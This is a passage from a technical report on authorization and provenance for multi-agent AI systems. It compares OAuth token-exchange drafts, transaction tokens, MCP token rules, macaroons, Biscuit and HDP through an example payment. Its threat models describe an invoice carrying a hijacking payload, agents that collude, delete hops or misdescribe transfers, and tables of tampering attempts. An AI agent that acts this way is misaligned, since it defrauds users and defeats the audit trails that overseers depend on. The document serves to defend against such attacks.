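The access token for Alice's payment doesn't contain the amount or the account number. Transaction tokens can carry both, but only within a trust domain, meaning one organization or another group of systems that share security rules (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026, *Transaction Tokens*).

When the payment agent's order reaches the bank, the bank's gateway exchanges the access token for a transaction token and passes that to the internal services. It might contain:

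```json
{
  "aud": "bank.example",
  "txn": "c41e-2217",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "transfer",
  "req_wl": "gateway.bank.example",
  "iat": 1796981404,
  "exp": 1796981464,
  "tctx": {
    "amount_eur": "480",
    "to_account": "SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT"
  },
  "rctx": {
    "agent": "payment-agent"
  }
}
```

The txn claim uniquely identifies the transaction, and req_wl names the program that requested the token. The tctx claim holds details that must stay the same throughout the transaction, while rctx describes the circumstances of the request, such as the caller's network address.

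Each service checks the signature, the audience and the expiry time, then passes the token on unchanged. A thief who has taken over the fraud-checking service can't raise 480 to 4,800 in the token without invalidating the signature, and the ledger service can compare the amount in its instructions with the amount in the token. The token lasts for minutes at most. Like a nonce, the txn value reveals a replay only if the service keeps a record of the values it has received.

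A service may ask for a replacement token with extra details or narrower permissions. The replacement can't expand what the original allowed or change its transaction identifier, subject or audience. It must also preserve the list of programs that requested tokens, but the draft lets each organization decide how.

If the company that runs Alice's agents used the same system, it could put her limit of 500 into a token before the orchestrator started work. The original limit would then stay unchanged in the token, however much the orchestrator rewrote its instructions. That solves much of the rewriting problem for the few values that someone can set at the start. The account number isn't one of them, because it comes from the invoice. If the order already contains a thief's account number, the bank's transaction token will keep that number unchanged too.

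A signed transaction token whose sub claim names Alice doesn't necessarily mean that Alice, or anything holding her credentials, made a request. An internal program that starts a transaction, such as a scheduled payment, without an incoming token may name the user in an unsigned JSON object. The token service authenticates the program and decides whether to accept that name.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft isn't yet a standard. According to its status page, as of August the working group had reached consensus on version 11, which was waiting for a formal write-up, and planned to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft from April, proposes an extension that adds one field for the agent performing the action and another for the person or system that started it.

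### Identity chaining: context between organizations

A transaction token is valid only in its own trust domain, so the company that runs Alice's agents can't send one to the bank. For that crossing, Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend the method that Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) set out in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. It uses an authorization server on each side:

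1. The payment agent gives its token to the server at agents.example and asks for a grant addressed to the bank's server.
2. The server at agents.example returns a signed grant, which in the draft's example lasts 60 seconds.
3. The payment agent presents the grant to the bank's authorization server.
4. The bank's server checks the signature with agents.example's public key, works out which customer the grant refers to and issues its own access token.
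5. The payment agent uses that token to order the transfer.

The two organizations must already trust each other, usually by having exchanged keys. Like the allow lists used with ARC, this requirement shuts out customers who build their own agents.

Either server may add, change or remove claims. Some changes are necessary because the same user may be johndoe@a.example in one organization and doe.john@b.example in the other. Others protect privacy. In one of the draft's examples, a financial institution tells a payment company about a customer's $10,000 transaction limit but leaves out that the customer has a premium account. A server could remove the list of earlier agents for the same reason.

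The method therefore gives the bank less to check than an ARC chain does. A request that crosses three organizations goes through the same procedure at each border, and the bank's server receives only the last grant. It can't verify what the first organization signed, or tell whether a missing claim was removed for privacy or never existed. If Alice disputes the payment, an investigator has to collect the earlier steps from each organization's logs.

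Identity chaining is closer to becoming a standard than transaction tokens are. In August, the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues was in the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track.

### Passing tokens on in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to outside programs and data. A program that offers tools this way, called an MCP server, often has to call another service. For example, a payment tool might receive Alice's token from her agent and then need access to the bank.

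The tool must not forward the token it received. Authorization is optional in the July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which was current in September. Where a server uses it, the client must ask for a token for that server, and the server must check that the token was issued for it, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. Servers should also tell clients which scopes they need, so that clients don't ask for more access than the task requires (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

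*Authenticating an MCP Server to an External API* (Bluchet, 2026) shows how easily a developer can break the rule against forwarding tokens. Bluchet's garage software has an MCP server that looks up car parts in a separate application. The first version copied the user's token from the incoming request into the outgoing one. This worked, and the parts application could identify the user, but it was accepting a token addressed to the garage software.

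In the corrected version, the garage software logs in to the parts application with its own credentials and names the user in a separate header. Under RFC 8693's definitions this is delegation, because the garage software keeps its own identity while acting for the user. However, the parts application has to trust that the garage software has named the right user.

Obeying MCP's rule therefore doesn't guarantee good evidence. For Alice's payment, the bank's records would depend on how the tool obtained its access:

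| How the payment tool calls the bank | Whom the bank can identify | Evidence that the call is for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards Alice's token, which MCP forbids | Alice only | Her token, though anyone with a copy could use it |
| Uses its own token and names Alice in a header | The tool | The tool's word |
| Exchanges her token without an actor token | Alice only | The authorization server's signature |
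| Exchanges her token with an actor token | Alice and the tool | The authorization server's signature |

Companies can also make the decision for their employees. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension, stable since June, that lets a company's login system control which MCP servers its staff can use. Employees log in once instead of approving each server separately. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are among the companies adopting it. This removes prompts that people tend to click through, but also a record of the employee's consent. If Alice paid the invoice at work, her login would show that her employer allowed the payment tool to act for her, and the bank would need other evidence that she had asked the tool to make the payment.

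## OAuth drafts that sign each step of a delegation

Only the authorization server signs an exchanged token, so if a thief tricks the server or takes it over, the bank has nothing to check the token against. Three individual Internet-Drafts from June and July 2026 add signed evidence for each hop. No working group has adopted any of them.

To test them on a longer chain, suppose the payment agent reaches the bank through a separate payment tool. After Alice instructs her orchestrator, the request makes three hops:

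```text
orchestrator -> payment agent -> payment tool -> bank
```

### Declared and verified chains

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, or ways to record such a chain. Each profile combines one of two kinds of evidence with one of three levels of disclosure. The first agent picks a profile when the task begins, and nobody can change it during the task.

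In a **declared** chain, the server must add each new agent to the end of the list and may not insert, delete or reorder earlier ones. The only evidence that the list is accurate is the server's own signature. In a **verified** chain, each agent also signs its step, so an auditor can check the server's list later.

Both kinds are stricter than ordinary token exchange. The server must normally check that the agent requesting a new token was an intended recipient of the old one, which is similar to Dissanayaka's proposed remedy for splicing. The bank may also act on the earlier names in the chain, so it can refuse every token that lists a compromised orchestrator if the profile discloses that orchestrator's name.

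### Signing a step and committing to it

When the payment agent needs a token for the payment tool, it signs a step proof and sends it to the server along with the token it received. The proof might contain:

```json
{
  "ctx": "actor-chain-verified-full-step-sig-v1",
  "acti": "91d7e2...",
  "prev": "a41c09...",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}
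  },
  "target_context": {"aud": "payment-tool", "request_id": "2217"},
  "iat": 1796981400
}
```

The `acti` value is a random identifier that stays the same for the whole task, and `prev` is a digest covering all the earlier steps. The target context names the next recipient and can also carry a request number to distinguish two requests to the same recipient. The `ctx` value ties the signature to one profile, so nobody can reuse it under another. The server typically rejects a proof whose timestamp is more than about a minute off.

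The server then adds the proof to a running digest. Write Pₙ for the nth step proof, hₙ for its digest and cₙ for the state of the chain after n steps. Leaving out two format labels:

hₙ = SHA-256(Pₙ)

cₙ = SHA-256(server, acti, profile, cₙ₋₁, hₙ)

The server supplies a random c₀ at the start. At each step, it signs a commitment containing cₙ₋₁, hₙ and cₙ, and puts that commitment in the new token. Changing an early step proof would change its digest and every later value of c.

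The token contains digests of the step proofs, not the proofs, so the bank can verify that the server signed digests that fit together, but not that the payment agent signed anything. An investigator would have to ask the server for P₂, compute its digest and compare it with h₂. If nobody kept P₂, the digest can't show who signed it. Prasad and colleagues therefore recommend that servers keep step proofs, and the public keys for checking them, for as long as any related token is valid, plus an audit period.

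An agent joins the chain only when it calls another party, so the bank at the end never joins. But the bank can sign an optional acknowledgment that it accepted the request, once it has carried the request out or saved it reliably. The payment tool could show this if the bank later denied receiving the order, but the acknowledgment wouldn't prove that the bank paid the right amount.

### Hiding part of the chain

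The three levels of disclosure determine which agents' names appear in the token:

| Level | What the bank sees | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The orchestrator, payment agent and payment tool, in order | An emergency software fix, where the deployment service must see that an engineer, an incident commander and a security approver took part |
| Subset | Any of the three that the server selects, in order, or none | A review of a company acquisition, where some reviewers may not know about the others |
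| Actor-only | The payment tool | A bank's wire-payment system, where the fraud check needs to know only that the sanctions check called it |

At the subset level, the bank can't tell whether any names are missing, or how many. It may base its decision only on the names it sees, so a bank that wants to refuse compromised orchestrators needs full disclosure or a subset that includes them.

The acquisition example doesn't quite work. The chief executive is supposed to see more of the chain than the reviewers, but the last reviewer, an antitrust lawyer, receives the token first and can read it. The server therefore can't include any name the lawyer isn't allowed to know. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave encrypted disclosure to future work. Until then, the chief executive would have to get the other names from the server's records.

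Hiding names also weakens the signatures. If the server hides the orchestrator from the payment tool, the tool signs a digest of the earlier steps that doesn't reveal who took part in them. Its signature therefore can't serve as evidence that the server falsified the beginning of the chain. No profile hides anything from the server or stops parties who pool their tokens from matching them by `acti`.

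### Carrying the agents' signatures in the token

*OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) puts the agents' signatures in the token itself, so the bank can check them before it pays. At each hop, the agent joining the chain signs a proof that names the agent, the person it acts for and the service that may receive the new token. McGuinness calls the last item the target binding, and the server must not issue a token for any other recipient.

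In a companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), the server that adds an agent to the chain signs a receipt for that hop. The receipt is evidence of which server added the payment agent, while a hop proof is evidence that the payment agent's key took part. The bank can require either or both.

Suppose that the bank accepts tokens from auth.agents.example, the server of the company that runs Alice's agents. Her token arrives with this content, shortened here and with the newest agent first:

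```text
issuer:     auth.agents.example
recipient:  transfers.bank.example
subject:    alice
agents:     payment-tool, payment-agent, orchestrator

P3  signer=payment-tool   subject=alice  target=transfers.bank.example  prh=7c02e9
P2  signer=payment-agent  subject=alice  target=payment-tool            prh=b81f4d
P1  signer=orchestrator   subject=alice  target=payment-agent
```

Each proof also has an expiry time and a unique identifier. The `prh` value is the digest of the previous proof:

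prhₙ = SHA-256(Pₙ₋₁)

So b81f4d is the digest of P₁, and 7c02e9 is the digest of P₂. The first proof has no `prh`. Because the payment tool signs the digest of P₂, which contains the digest of P₁, its signature fixes every earlier proof. The receipts form a separate chain in the same way, and each can include the identifier of the matching proof. Including it exposes a thief who swaps in another genuine set of proofs from the same agents.

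### Tampering with Alice's chain

An outsider who edits the token invalidates the server's signature. A thief who controls auth.agents.example can sign any token, so the bank has to rely on the agents' signatures to detect changes. We assume that the thief has none of the agents' keys, that the bank requires a proof for every agent, and that the bank obtained the agents' public keys from an independent source.

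| What the thief does | What fails |
|---|---|
| Removes the orchestrator and P₁ | P₂ is now the oldest proof, and the oldest may not have a `prh` |
| Removes the payment agent and P₂ | The `prh` in P₃ doesn't match P₁ |
| Removes the payment tool and P₃ | The newest proof is now P₂, which allows only the payment tool as recipient |
| Inserts the payroll agent with a forged proof | The signature doesn't verify with the payroll agent's key |
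| Swaps the payment agent and the payment tool, along with their proofs | The `prh` values no longer match |
| Swaps the two names but leaves the proofs alone | The names don't line up with the signers |
| Splices in a genuine proof that the payroll agent signed for Bob, as the newest proof | The proof's subject is Bob, and its `prh` doesn't match Alice's chain |

The subject check applies only to the newest proof, because organizations may use different names for the same person. A thief who also steals the payment tool's key can therefore take the payroll agent's genuine proof for Bob and sign a new proof on top of it, with the correct digest and Alice as the subject. All the checks pass, and the payroll agent appears to have worked for Alice. To prevent this, McGuinness advises banks that need a continuous record of the subject to require the same name in every proof or use a trusted list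 of equivalent names.

### What a dishonest server can still do

A dishonest server can avoid the checks most simply by issuing a token without proofs, which works against any bank that treats proofs as optional. Banks can publish a requirement for proofs, but during a gradual rollout many would have to accept tokens from agents that can't sign yet.

A server can also use genuine proofs twice. The agents sign before the token exists, so their proofs cover the recipient and the period but not a particular token. Until the proofs expire, the server can put them in a second token for the same bank and send another 480 euros. The bank can detect this if it keeps a record of the proofs' identifiers. Alternatively, the server can choose the token's identifier in advance and give it to the agent to sign, or the bank can require receipts that contain that identifier.

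McGuinness's design may also let the server hide the start of a chain. An agent can't read an opaque token, so a payment agent holding one depends on someone else for the digest of P₁. A dishonest server could tell it that no earlier proof exists, obtain a P₂ without a `prh` and leave the orchestrator out of the token. The bank would then receive a chain of two agents that looks complete. A step proof in the design by Prasad and colleagues is better in this respect because the agent signs the names of the earlier agents it can see as well as a digest.

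In that design, however, a dishonest server can more easily invent a whole step, because the bank never receives the agents' signatures. An audit would expose the invented step when the server failed to produce a valid proof for it, but by then the bank would already have sent the money.

The server may also issue several tokens from the same point in a verified chain. A valid token doesn't show whether others exist, so two branches of Alice's task could each pay 480 euros. The branches would share an `acti` value, so the bank could add up the payments if it kept a total for each task.

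### What colluding agents can still do

If the server is honest but the orchestrator and the payment agent collude, they can't forge the payment tool's signature or blame the payroll agent. But the payment agent can lend its key to another program, whose work will then appear under the payment agent's name. The two can also send data through a third agent that never requests a token and so won't appear in the chain.

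The honest reader agent is missing for the same reason, and neither design can merge that agent's branch of the work with Alice's instruction.

If an agent colludes with its own authorization server, the bank loses its second source of evidence for that hop. McGuinness concedes that neither proofs nor receipts detect this. Prasad and colleagues assume that no such collusion occurs in a declared chain. Their verified chain makes some of the resulting false records easier to detect afterwards.

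### Recording what each agent passed on

The signatures so far cover names and recipients, but the bank also needs to know that Alice set a limit of 500 euros. The delegation-chain draft by Liu and colleagues adds a record of what one agent allowed the next to do. For the hop from the orchestrator to the payment agent, it might contain:

```json
{
  "delegator_id": "spiffe://agents.example/orchestrator",
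  "delegatee_id": "spiffe://agents.example/payment-agent",
  "delegation_timestamp": 1796981390,
  "root_evidence_ref": "alice-approval-5512",
  "scope": "payments",
  "delegated_policy": {
    "type": "rego",
    "content": "allow { input.amount_eur <= 500 }",
    "entry_point": "allow"
  },
  "operation_summary": "Pay invoice 2217",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..."
}
```

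The rule here is simplified and written in Rego, a language for rules that a computer can enforce. The bank can run it on the order, which passes if the amount is 480 and fails if it is 5,000. Each hop's scope must be the same as the previous one or narrower, so a later agent can't turn permission to read an account into permission to pay from it. It may be hard to prove that one Rego rule is narrower than another, but the bank could run the rules from every hop and pay only if all of them allow the payment.

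The authorization server signs every record. The delegating agent may sign too, which makes it harder for either the server or that agent to invent or deny the delegation alone. The agent that receives the authority doesn't sign. A thief who controls Alice's orchestrator could therefore sign a record that names the payroll agent, and the bank would rely on the server to have checked that the payroll agent took part. In McGuinness's proofs, the receiving agent signs, but the delegating agent doesn't confirm whom it chose. Using both methods would give the bank signatures from both agents.

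Alice's consent is also easier to trace here, because the record above refers to her original approval, which an investigator could look up. Neither the actor-chain draft nor a hop proof includes anything from Alice. In the actor-chain draft, the first agent logs in with its own credentials and the server chooses the subject. In a hop proof, the subject is whoever the agent believes it is working for.

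The server can also pause a delegation and ask Alice to approve it, for example when the orchestrator tries to use a new agent, the task is risky, or the request is about to go to another organization. It can skip the question if she has already given a standing approval.

The other two drafts could carry Alice's limit as an extra field in the recipient information that each agent signs, but they treat unfamiliar fields differently. McGuinness tells recipients to ignore fields they don't recognize, so a bank that doesn't recognize the limit might pay 5,000 euros. Prasad and colleagues require a server in another organization to preserve an unfamiliar restriction or refuse the request. Refusing is safer for payments, but one company's new field can then block every transaction with a partner that hasn't updated its software.

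### Crossing into the bank's systems

So far in the example, the bank accepts tokens directly from auth.agents.example. If it doesn't, the payment tool has to exchange the token at the bank's own authorization server, which may identify Alice only by a customer number.

For this exchange, Prasad and colleagues have the bank's server copy the profile, the task identifier and any commitment into the new token unchanged. The server may replace "alice" with the customer number, but no agent's signature connects the two identifiers, so an investigator has to rely on the server's record that both refer to the same person.

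Changing the name causes more trouble for hop proofs. If the bank's server replaces "alice" without adding an agent, McGuinness requires it to drop the proofs, because the subject in the newest proof no longer matches the token. The bank's transfer service then doesn't receive the agents' signatures. According to McGuinness, the records in the delegation-chain draft get new signatures when a request passes from one organization to another, so the bank has to trust whichever server signed them last.

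### The three drafts compared

| | Actor chains | Hop proofs and receipts | Delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The server, plus each acting agent in verified profiles | The acting agent signs proofs and the server signs receipts | The server, plus the delegating agent if it chooses |
| What the evidence ties together | The visible agents, subject, next recipient and earlier steps | The agent, subject, next recipient and previous proof | The two agents at the hop and what one allowed the other to do |
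| Trust in the server | Complete for declared chains; until an audit for verified ones | Limited, if the bank requires proofs and gets the keys elsewhere | High, unless the delegating agents sign |
| Disclosure | All agents, a selection or only the current one | All the proofs or none | A record for each hop |
| Added size | One commitment, about 550 bytes with the draft's example values | 400 to 800 bytes per proof, and about twice that with receipts | One record per hop, including any rules |
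| Latest version | 01, June 15, 2026 | 00, July 4, 2026 | 00, June 6, 2026 |
| Expiry date | December 17, 2026 | January 5, 2027 | December 8, 2026 |

The actor-chain design is more compact and private than hop proofs, because its commitment stays the same size however many agents take part and doesn't reveal their names. But with this design, the bank can't check the agents' signatures before it makes a payment. If nobody can reverse the payment, hop proofs seem worth the extra 1.2 to 2.4 kilobytes that Alice's three agents would add. The smaller commitment is probably enough for a task within one company, whose auditors can get the server's records.

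A set of hop proofs is harder to shorten for privacy. Removing an old proof leaves a digest that matches nothing, so the server must send all the proofs or none. Anyone who receives a proof can also show it to others as evidence that the agent took part, long after the token expires.

An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its authors publish a new version, so two of these could expire within days of each other in December. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile*, which hop proofs and receipts depend on, was set to expire on November 1. McGuinness notes that the drafts overlap and hopes to inform a working group discussion about combining them.

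### Where the signing keys come from

To check P₂, the bank needs to know which public key belongs to the payment agent. A bank may deal with a few dozen authorization servers but thousands of agents, and McGuinness's draft requires the bank to reject the whole set of proofs if it lacks a trusted key for even one signer.

The companies involved can register their agents' keys in advance. This gives the bank the most independence from the authorization server. It suits a few long-lived agents but is less practical for an orchestrator that starts new agents every few minutes.

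Workload identity systems automatically give each workload, or running program, a name and short-lived credentials after checking what it is and where it runs. SPIFFE, an open standard for this, uses names such as spiffe://agents.example/payment-agent. The IETF also has a workload identity working group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments). Liu and colleagues accept SPIFFE names as well as names that refer to a workload identity token, a signed statement of which agent a program is. When a delegating agent signs, its name must lead to a public key that the verifier can use.

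The bank could instead take the payment agent's key from the server's receipt, if the receipt includes it. Nobody would then have to maintain a separate directory, but a dishonest server could put its own key in the receipt and sign as the payment agent. The same weakness appears if agents.example runs both the authorization server and the workload identity system and a thief takes over both.

### One program or one running copy

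Suppose agents.example runs 40 copies of the payment agent, and a malicious invoice hijacks one of them. If "payment-agent" names the software and all the copies share a key, the signature can't show which copy sent the money, and the company may have to shut down all 40. If each copy has its own name and key, the company can isolate the hijacked one, but the bank then receives signatures from agents it has never seen. The copy may also have stopped running by the time Alice complains, so somebody has to keep its public key and a record of what it was.

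OAuth hasn't always distinguished between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this problem in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The problem is harder when an agent creates a subagent, because the service it calls may need to check which software the subagent runs, which agent created it, or only what it may do. Flanagan points out that not all of these checks are about identity, and that a service can sometimes check an agent's authority without identifying who granted it.

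Whether a name identifies the agent's software or one running copy of it affects the records. Prasad and colleagues compare agents' names exactly and require each name to stay the same throughout a task. Suppose one copy of the payment agent crashes and another takes over. If each copy had its own name, the second would count as a different agent and would have to obtain its own authority to continue. If the name identified only the software, the second copy could continue, but the chain wouldn't show that a different copy had taken over. A two-part name, with one part for the software and one for the copy, would let the bank write its rules for the software and let an investigator find the copy.

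Precise names also make people easier to track. Flanagan worries that services could use agents' identifiers to link one person's activities in different parts of their life, such as a medical appointment and a job search. The name of an agent that works only for Alice can identify her even if it doesn't mention her, and every proof the agent signs with a long-lived key is another record that can be linked to her. Replacing the key often would help only if many other customers' agents share the permanent part of the agent's name.

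## Macaroons, Biscuit and HDP: tokens that agents extend themselves

With the OAuth designs, an orchestrator that starts new agents every few minutes has to contact an authorization server for each new token. Anyone who holds a macaroon or Biscuit token can instead add a restriction, such as a lower spending limit, and give the narrower token to another agent without contacting the issuer.

Tokens in the Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) also gain a signed entry at each hop, but the entries record what agents did instead of limiting what they may do. In the current version, an agent can't add an entry alone.

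### Macaroons: a chain of keyed hashes

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats and a single signature. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed it as a more flexible kind of browser cookie. The signature is an HMAC, a digest computed from the message and a secret key.

Suppose the bank issues Alice a macaroon for payments from her account. It keeps a secret root key K and computes the first signature from the identifier:

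s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To add the nth caveat, cₙ, the holder uses the current signature as the key:

sₙ = HMAC(sₙ₋₁, cₙ)

The holder passes on the identifier, the caveats and sₙ, but not sₙ₋₁.

Alice's banking app adds a limit of 500 euros and gives the macaroon to her orchestrator. The orchestrator restricts it to one payee and 480 euros, then gives it to the payment agent:

```text
identifier   alice-2217
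caveat 1     amount_eur <= 500
caveat 2     payee = SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT
caveat 3     amount_eur <= 480
signature    s3
```

When an order arrives, the bank recomputes the signatures from K up to s₃ and compares the result with the signature in the macaroon. It then checks the order against every caveat. An order for 480 euros to the supplier passes.

A hijacked payment agent might try to get more out of it:

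| What the payment agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deletes caveat 3 | It needs s₂ as the new signature, but has only s₃ and can't work backward from it |
| Changes 480 to 5,000 in caveat 3 | It needs s₂ to compute the new signature |
| Adds a caveat allowing up to 5,000 | The signature verifies, but the bank still enforces the limits of 480 and 500 |
| Sends two orders for 480 | Both pass, unless the bank keeps a record of earlier orders |

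Every macaroon derived from Alice's has the same identifier, so the bank could add up the payments under alice-2217 and treat 500 euros as a total.

The new caveats don't restrict the orchestrator, which still has s₁ and can use it to send up to 500 euros to anyone. A thief who finds the orchestrator's copy in a log can do the same, since a macaroon is a bearer token. To guard against theft, Alice could add a caveat that requires the caller to sign with a particular private key.

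### Getting the account number from the supplier

The orchestrator took the account number in caveat 2 from the reader's summary. If a thief has put false bank details in the PDF, the caveat will restrict the payment to the thief's account.

A third-party caveat could prevent this by requiring proof from another service. In an example by Birgisson and colleagues, the other service confirms that a user has logged in. For Alice's invoice, it could be the supplier's own server:

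1. Before any agent opens the PDF, Alice's app chooses a random key r. It encrypts one copy of r under the macaroon's current signature, so that the bank can recover it. It encrypts another copy for supplier.example, together with a request for the account number for invoice 2217.
2. The app adds both encrypted copies to the macaroon as a caveat.
3. The payment agent sends the supplier's copy to supplier.example.
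4. The supplier uses r as the root key for a small macaroon of its own, with the caveat "payee = SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT".
5. The payment agent ties the supplier's macaroon to Alice's by hashing their signatures together, and sends both to the bank.
6. The bank recovers r, verifies both macaroons and enforces all their caveats.

The bank would then refuse to pay the thief's account, even though the bank has no relationship with the supplier. But the supplier has to run such a service, and Alice has to choose the service's address herself, because an address taken from the PDF could belong to the thief.

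### Only the bank can check a macaroon

Anyone who has K can create macaroons as well as check them, so the bank can't safely give K to an auditor. If Alice disputes a payment, her macaroon is poor evidence against her, because the bank could have made it with whatever caveats it liked.

Birgisson and colleagues accepted this limitation largely for speed. On their test server, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, signing with RSA took 458, and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000. Their Python prototype added a caveat in 55 microseconds and verified a macaroon in 96. They also outlined a public-key version, but it needed a new key pair for each delegation, which was slow with RSA.

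Macaroons also lack a formal standard, which *Macaroons* (Madden, 2024) lists among the reasons not to use them. They can still work with OAuth, since a caveat can hold ordinary token fields such as scope, audience or expiry time.

### Biscuit: the same idea with public keys

Biscuit replaces the shared secret with a chain of key pairs that each sign only once. It uses Ed25519, a much faster signature scheme than RSA. The Eclipse Foundation hosts the project, which released version 6.0.0 of its main library in June 2025.

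A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The bank signs block 0 with its long-term private key, sk₀. Whoever adds block n, with contents Dₙ, generates a new key pair for the next block and signs the new public key along with the contents:

sigₙ = Sign(skₙ, Dₙ, pkₙ₊₁)

The token contains the private key skₙ₊₁ so that the next holder can add a block. That holder signs the block with skₙ₊₁, destroys the key and puts a new private key in the token.

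Anyone with the bank's public key can verify the token. The verifier checks each signature in turn, using the public key from the block before, and then checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key. The payment agent can't remove the orchestrator's block because that would require an earlier private key, which the orchestrator didn't pass on. A holder can seal the token by replacing the private key with a final signature, after which nobody can add a block.

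Biscuit expresses permissions in a small logic language. Alice's token might contain:

```text
block 0:  right("alice-account", "pay");
block 1:  check if amount($a), $a <= 500;
block 2:  check if payee("SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT");
          check if amount($a), $a <= 480;
```

The bank supplies facts about the order, such as amount(5000). A hijacked payment agent could add a block with the false fact amount(100), but the checks in blocks 1 and 2 would ignore it because, by default, a check uses only facts from the bank, block 0 and its own block. The agent also can't give itself access to Alice's savings by adding another "right", because the bank's rules ignore facts in later blocks.

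In an example from Biscuit's documentation, adding one restriction increases a token from 249 to 385 bytes. The new signature and public key account for 96 of the 136 extra bytes. At that rate, a token with ten added restrictions would be about 1.6 kilobytes.

### Who added a restriction

The bank can verify that someone narrowed Alice's permission to 480 euros, but not who did it. The orchestrator signed block 2 with a temporary key that came with the token, and no registry connects that key to the orchestrator. The block would look the same if the payment agent had added it.

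This hardly matters when the bank decides whether to pay, because an extra restriction can't give anyone more access, but it does matter to an investigator who wants to know which agent chose the account number. Temporary keys do protect Alice's privacy, since services can't use them to link her agents' activities.

A block can also have an optional external signature, made with a long-term key that identifies the signer. The signer doesn't see the token, but receives enough information about the previous block to tie the signature to it. In Biscuit's 2024 specification this is a public key, and in Eclipse Foundation's *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* it is the previous signature. Alice could use this to require the supplier's signature on the account number:

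```text
check if payee($p), supplier_account($p)
    trusting ed25519/(the supplier's public key)
```

An agent could sign its own restrictions in the same way, but it doesn't have to unless an earlier check requires it.

### HDP: a record of the request

A Biscuit token can limit what the payment agent does without recording why Alice gave the permission. HDP keeps her request with the task and adds a description of what each agent did about it. Dalugoda, of the New Zealand company Helixar, introduced the protocol in March 2026. A token for Alice's invoice might look like this, with some fields left out:

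```json
{
  "header": {
    "token_id": "550e8400-...",
    "session_id": "alice-session-81",
    "expires_at": 1797098400000
  },
  "principal": {"id": "alice", "id_type": "opaque"},
  "scope": {
    "intent": "Pay invoice 2217, up to 500 euros",
    "authorized_tools": ["bank_transfer"],
    "max_hops": 3
  },
  "chain": [
    {"seq": 1, "agent_id": "orchestrator", "parent_hop": 0,
     "action_summary": "Ask payment agent to send 480 euros",
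     "hop_signature": "..."},
    {"seq": 2, "agent_id": "payment-agent", "parent_hop": 1,
     "action_summary": "Order transfer of 480 euros",
     "hop_signature": "..."}
  ],
  "signature": {"alg": "Ed25519", "value": "..."}
}
```

The issuer, which may be Alice or a system acting for her, signs the header, principal and scope. If the issuer is the company that runs her agents, its signature proves that the company recorded a request from Alice, not that she made one. An optional field can hold evidence that a human took part, such as a biometric check, but HDP doesn't define how to verify that evidence.

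The session identifier identifies the session in which Alice gave the instruction. The March design required a service to reject a token if it came from another session or had expired, by default after 24 hours. A thief could still reuse a copied token within the same session until it expired.

### Whose key signs each hop

Write R for the signature on Alice's request and Hₙ for the signature on the nth hop:

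R = Sign(sk, header, principal, scope)

Hₙ = Sign(sk, R, hop₁, H₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, Hₙ₋₁, hopₙ)

The March documents are inconsistent about who holds the key for Hₙ. In the first Internet-Draft, Helixar's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), each agent signs with its own private key, but the verifier checks the signature with the issuer's public key. That check would always fail unless the agents had the issuer's private key, in which case any agent could rewrite the whole record. Dalugoda's paper also mentions the agent's key, but adds that version 0.1 of the protocol uses the issuer's key for every signature.

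The latest draft of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, October 6, 2026) confirms that the issuer signs every hop. An agent sends its entry to the issuer and gets back the extended token. Each recorded delegation therefore needs a network request, much as in OAuth token exchange, and only verification works offline. Delegation between companies is also awkward, because one company's issuer has to sign for another company's agents.

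The payment agent signs nothing, so H₂ proves only that the issuer recorded a claim about the agent. Dalugoda acknowledges that the agent may not have agreed to the hop or known about it.

Dalugoda plans to let agents sign with a new key for each delegation. The delegating agent would sign that key into the chain, which resembles Biscuit's chain of keys, and a verifier would still need only the issuer's public key beforehand. The plan doesn't yet cover what happens if someone steals an agent's key during a task. Issuer signing will remain the default, partly because developers using the original version of OAuth found it hard to make every client sign its requests.

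### What a dishonest agent can do to the record

We assume here that the issuer is honest but signs any entry an agent submits.

| What the agent does | Does the record verify? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes hop 1 and keeps hop 2 | No | The signatures on both hops |
| Submits a hop in the payroll agent's name | Yes | An issuer that checks who is submitting each hop |
| Deletes the last hop | Yes | Someone else's copy of the longer record |
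| Delegates without adding a hop | Yes | A tool gateway that records calls independently |
| Describes the transfer falsely | Yes | The bank's own record of the transfer |
| Records a payment for Carol under Alice's token | Yes | A log of which request triggered the payment |

Deleting the last hop goes undetected because each signature covers only the hops up to its own. If the orchestrator removes hop 2, R and H₁ still verify and nothing indicates that the payment agent took part. Dalugoda's paper had stated that removing any hop would make verification fail, but Dalugoda added a section on this weakness in the draft of August 3.

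As a partial remedy, Dalugoda suggests that the bank record which agent presented the token and that an auditor compare that agent's name with the last one in the chain. This would catch an outsider who presents an old, shorter copy, but not an orchestrator that deletes its subagents' hops and presents the token itself, because the names would match.

Biscuit protects against shortening better than HDP does. Anyone who receives an HDP record can cut off its end, but an agent can shorten a Biscuit token only if it has an earlier private key.

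An agent can also extend the same HDP record twice, creating two valid versions with different endings. The issuer can prevent this by tracking the newest version and refusing to extend any other.

### From access check to audit record

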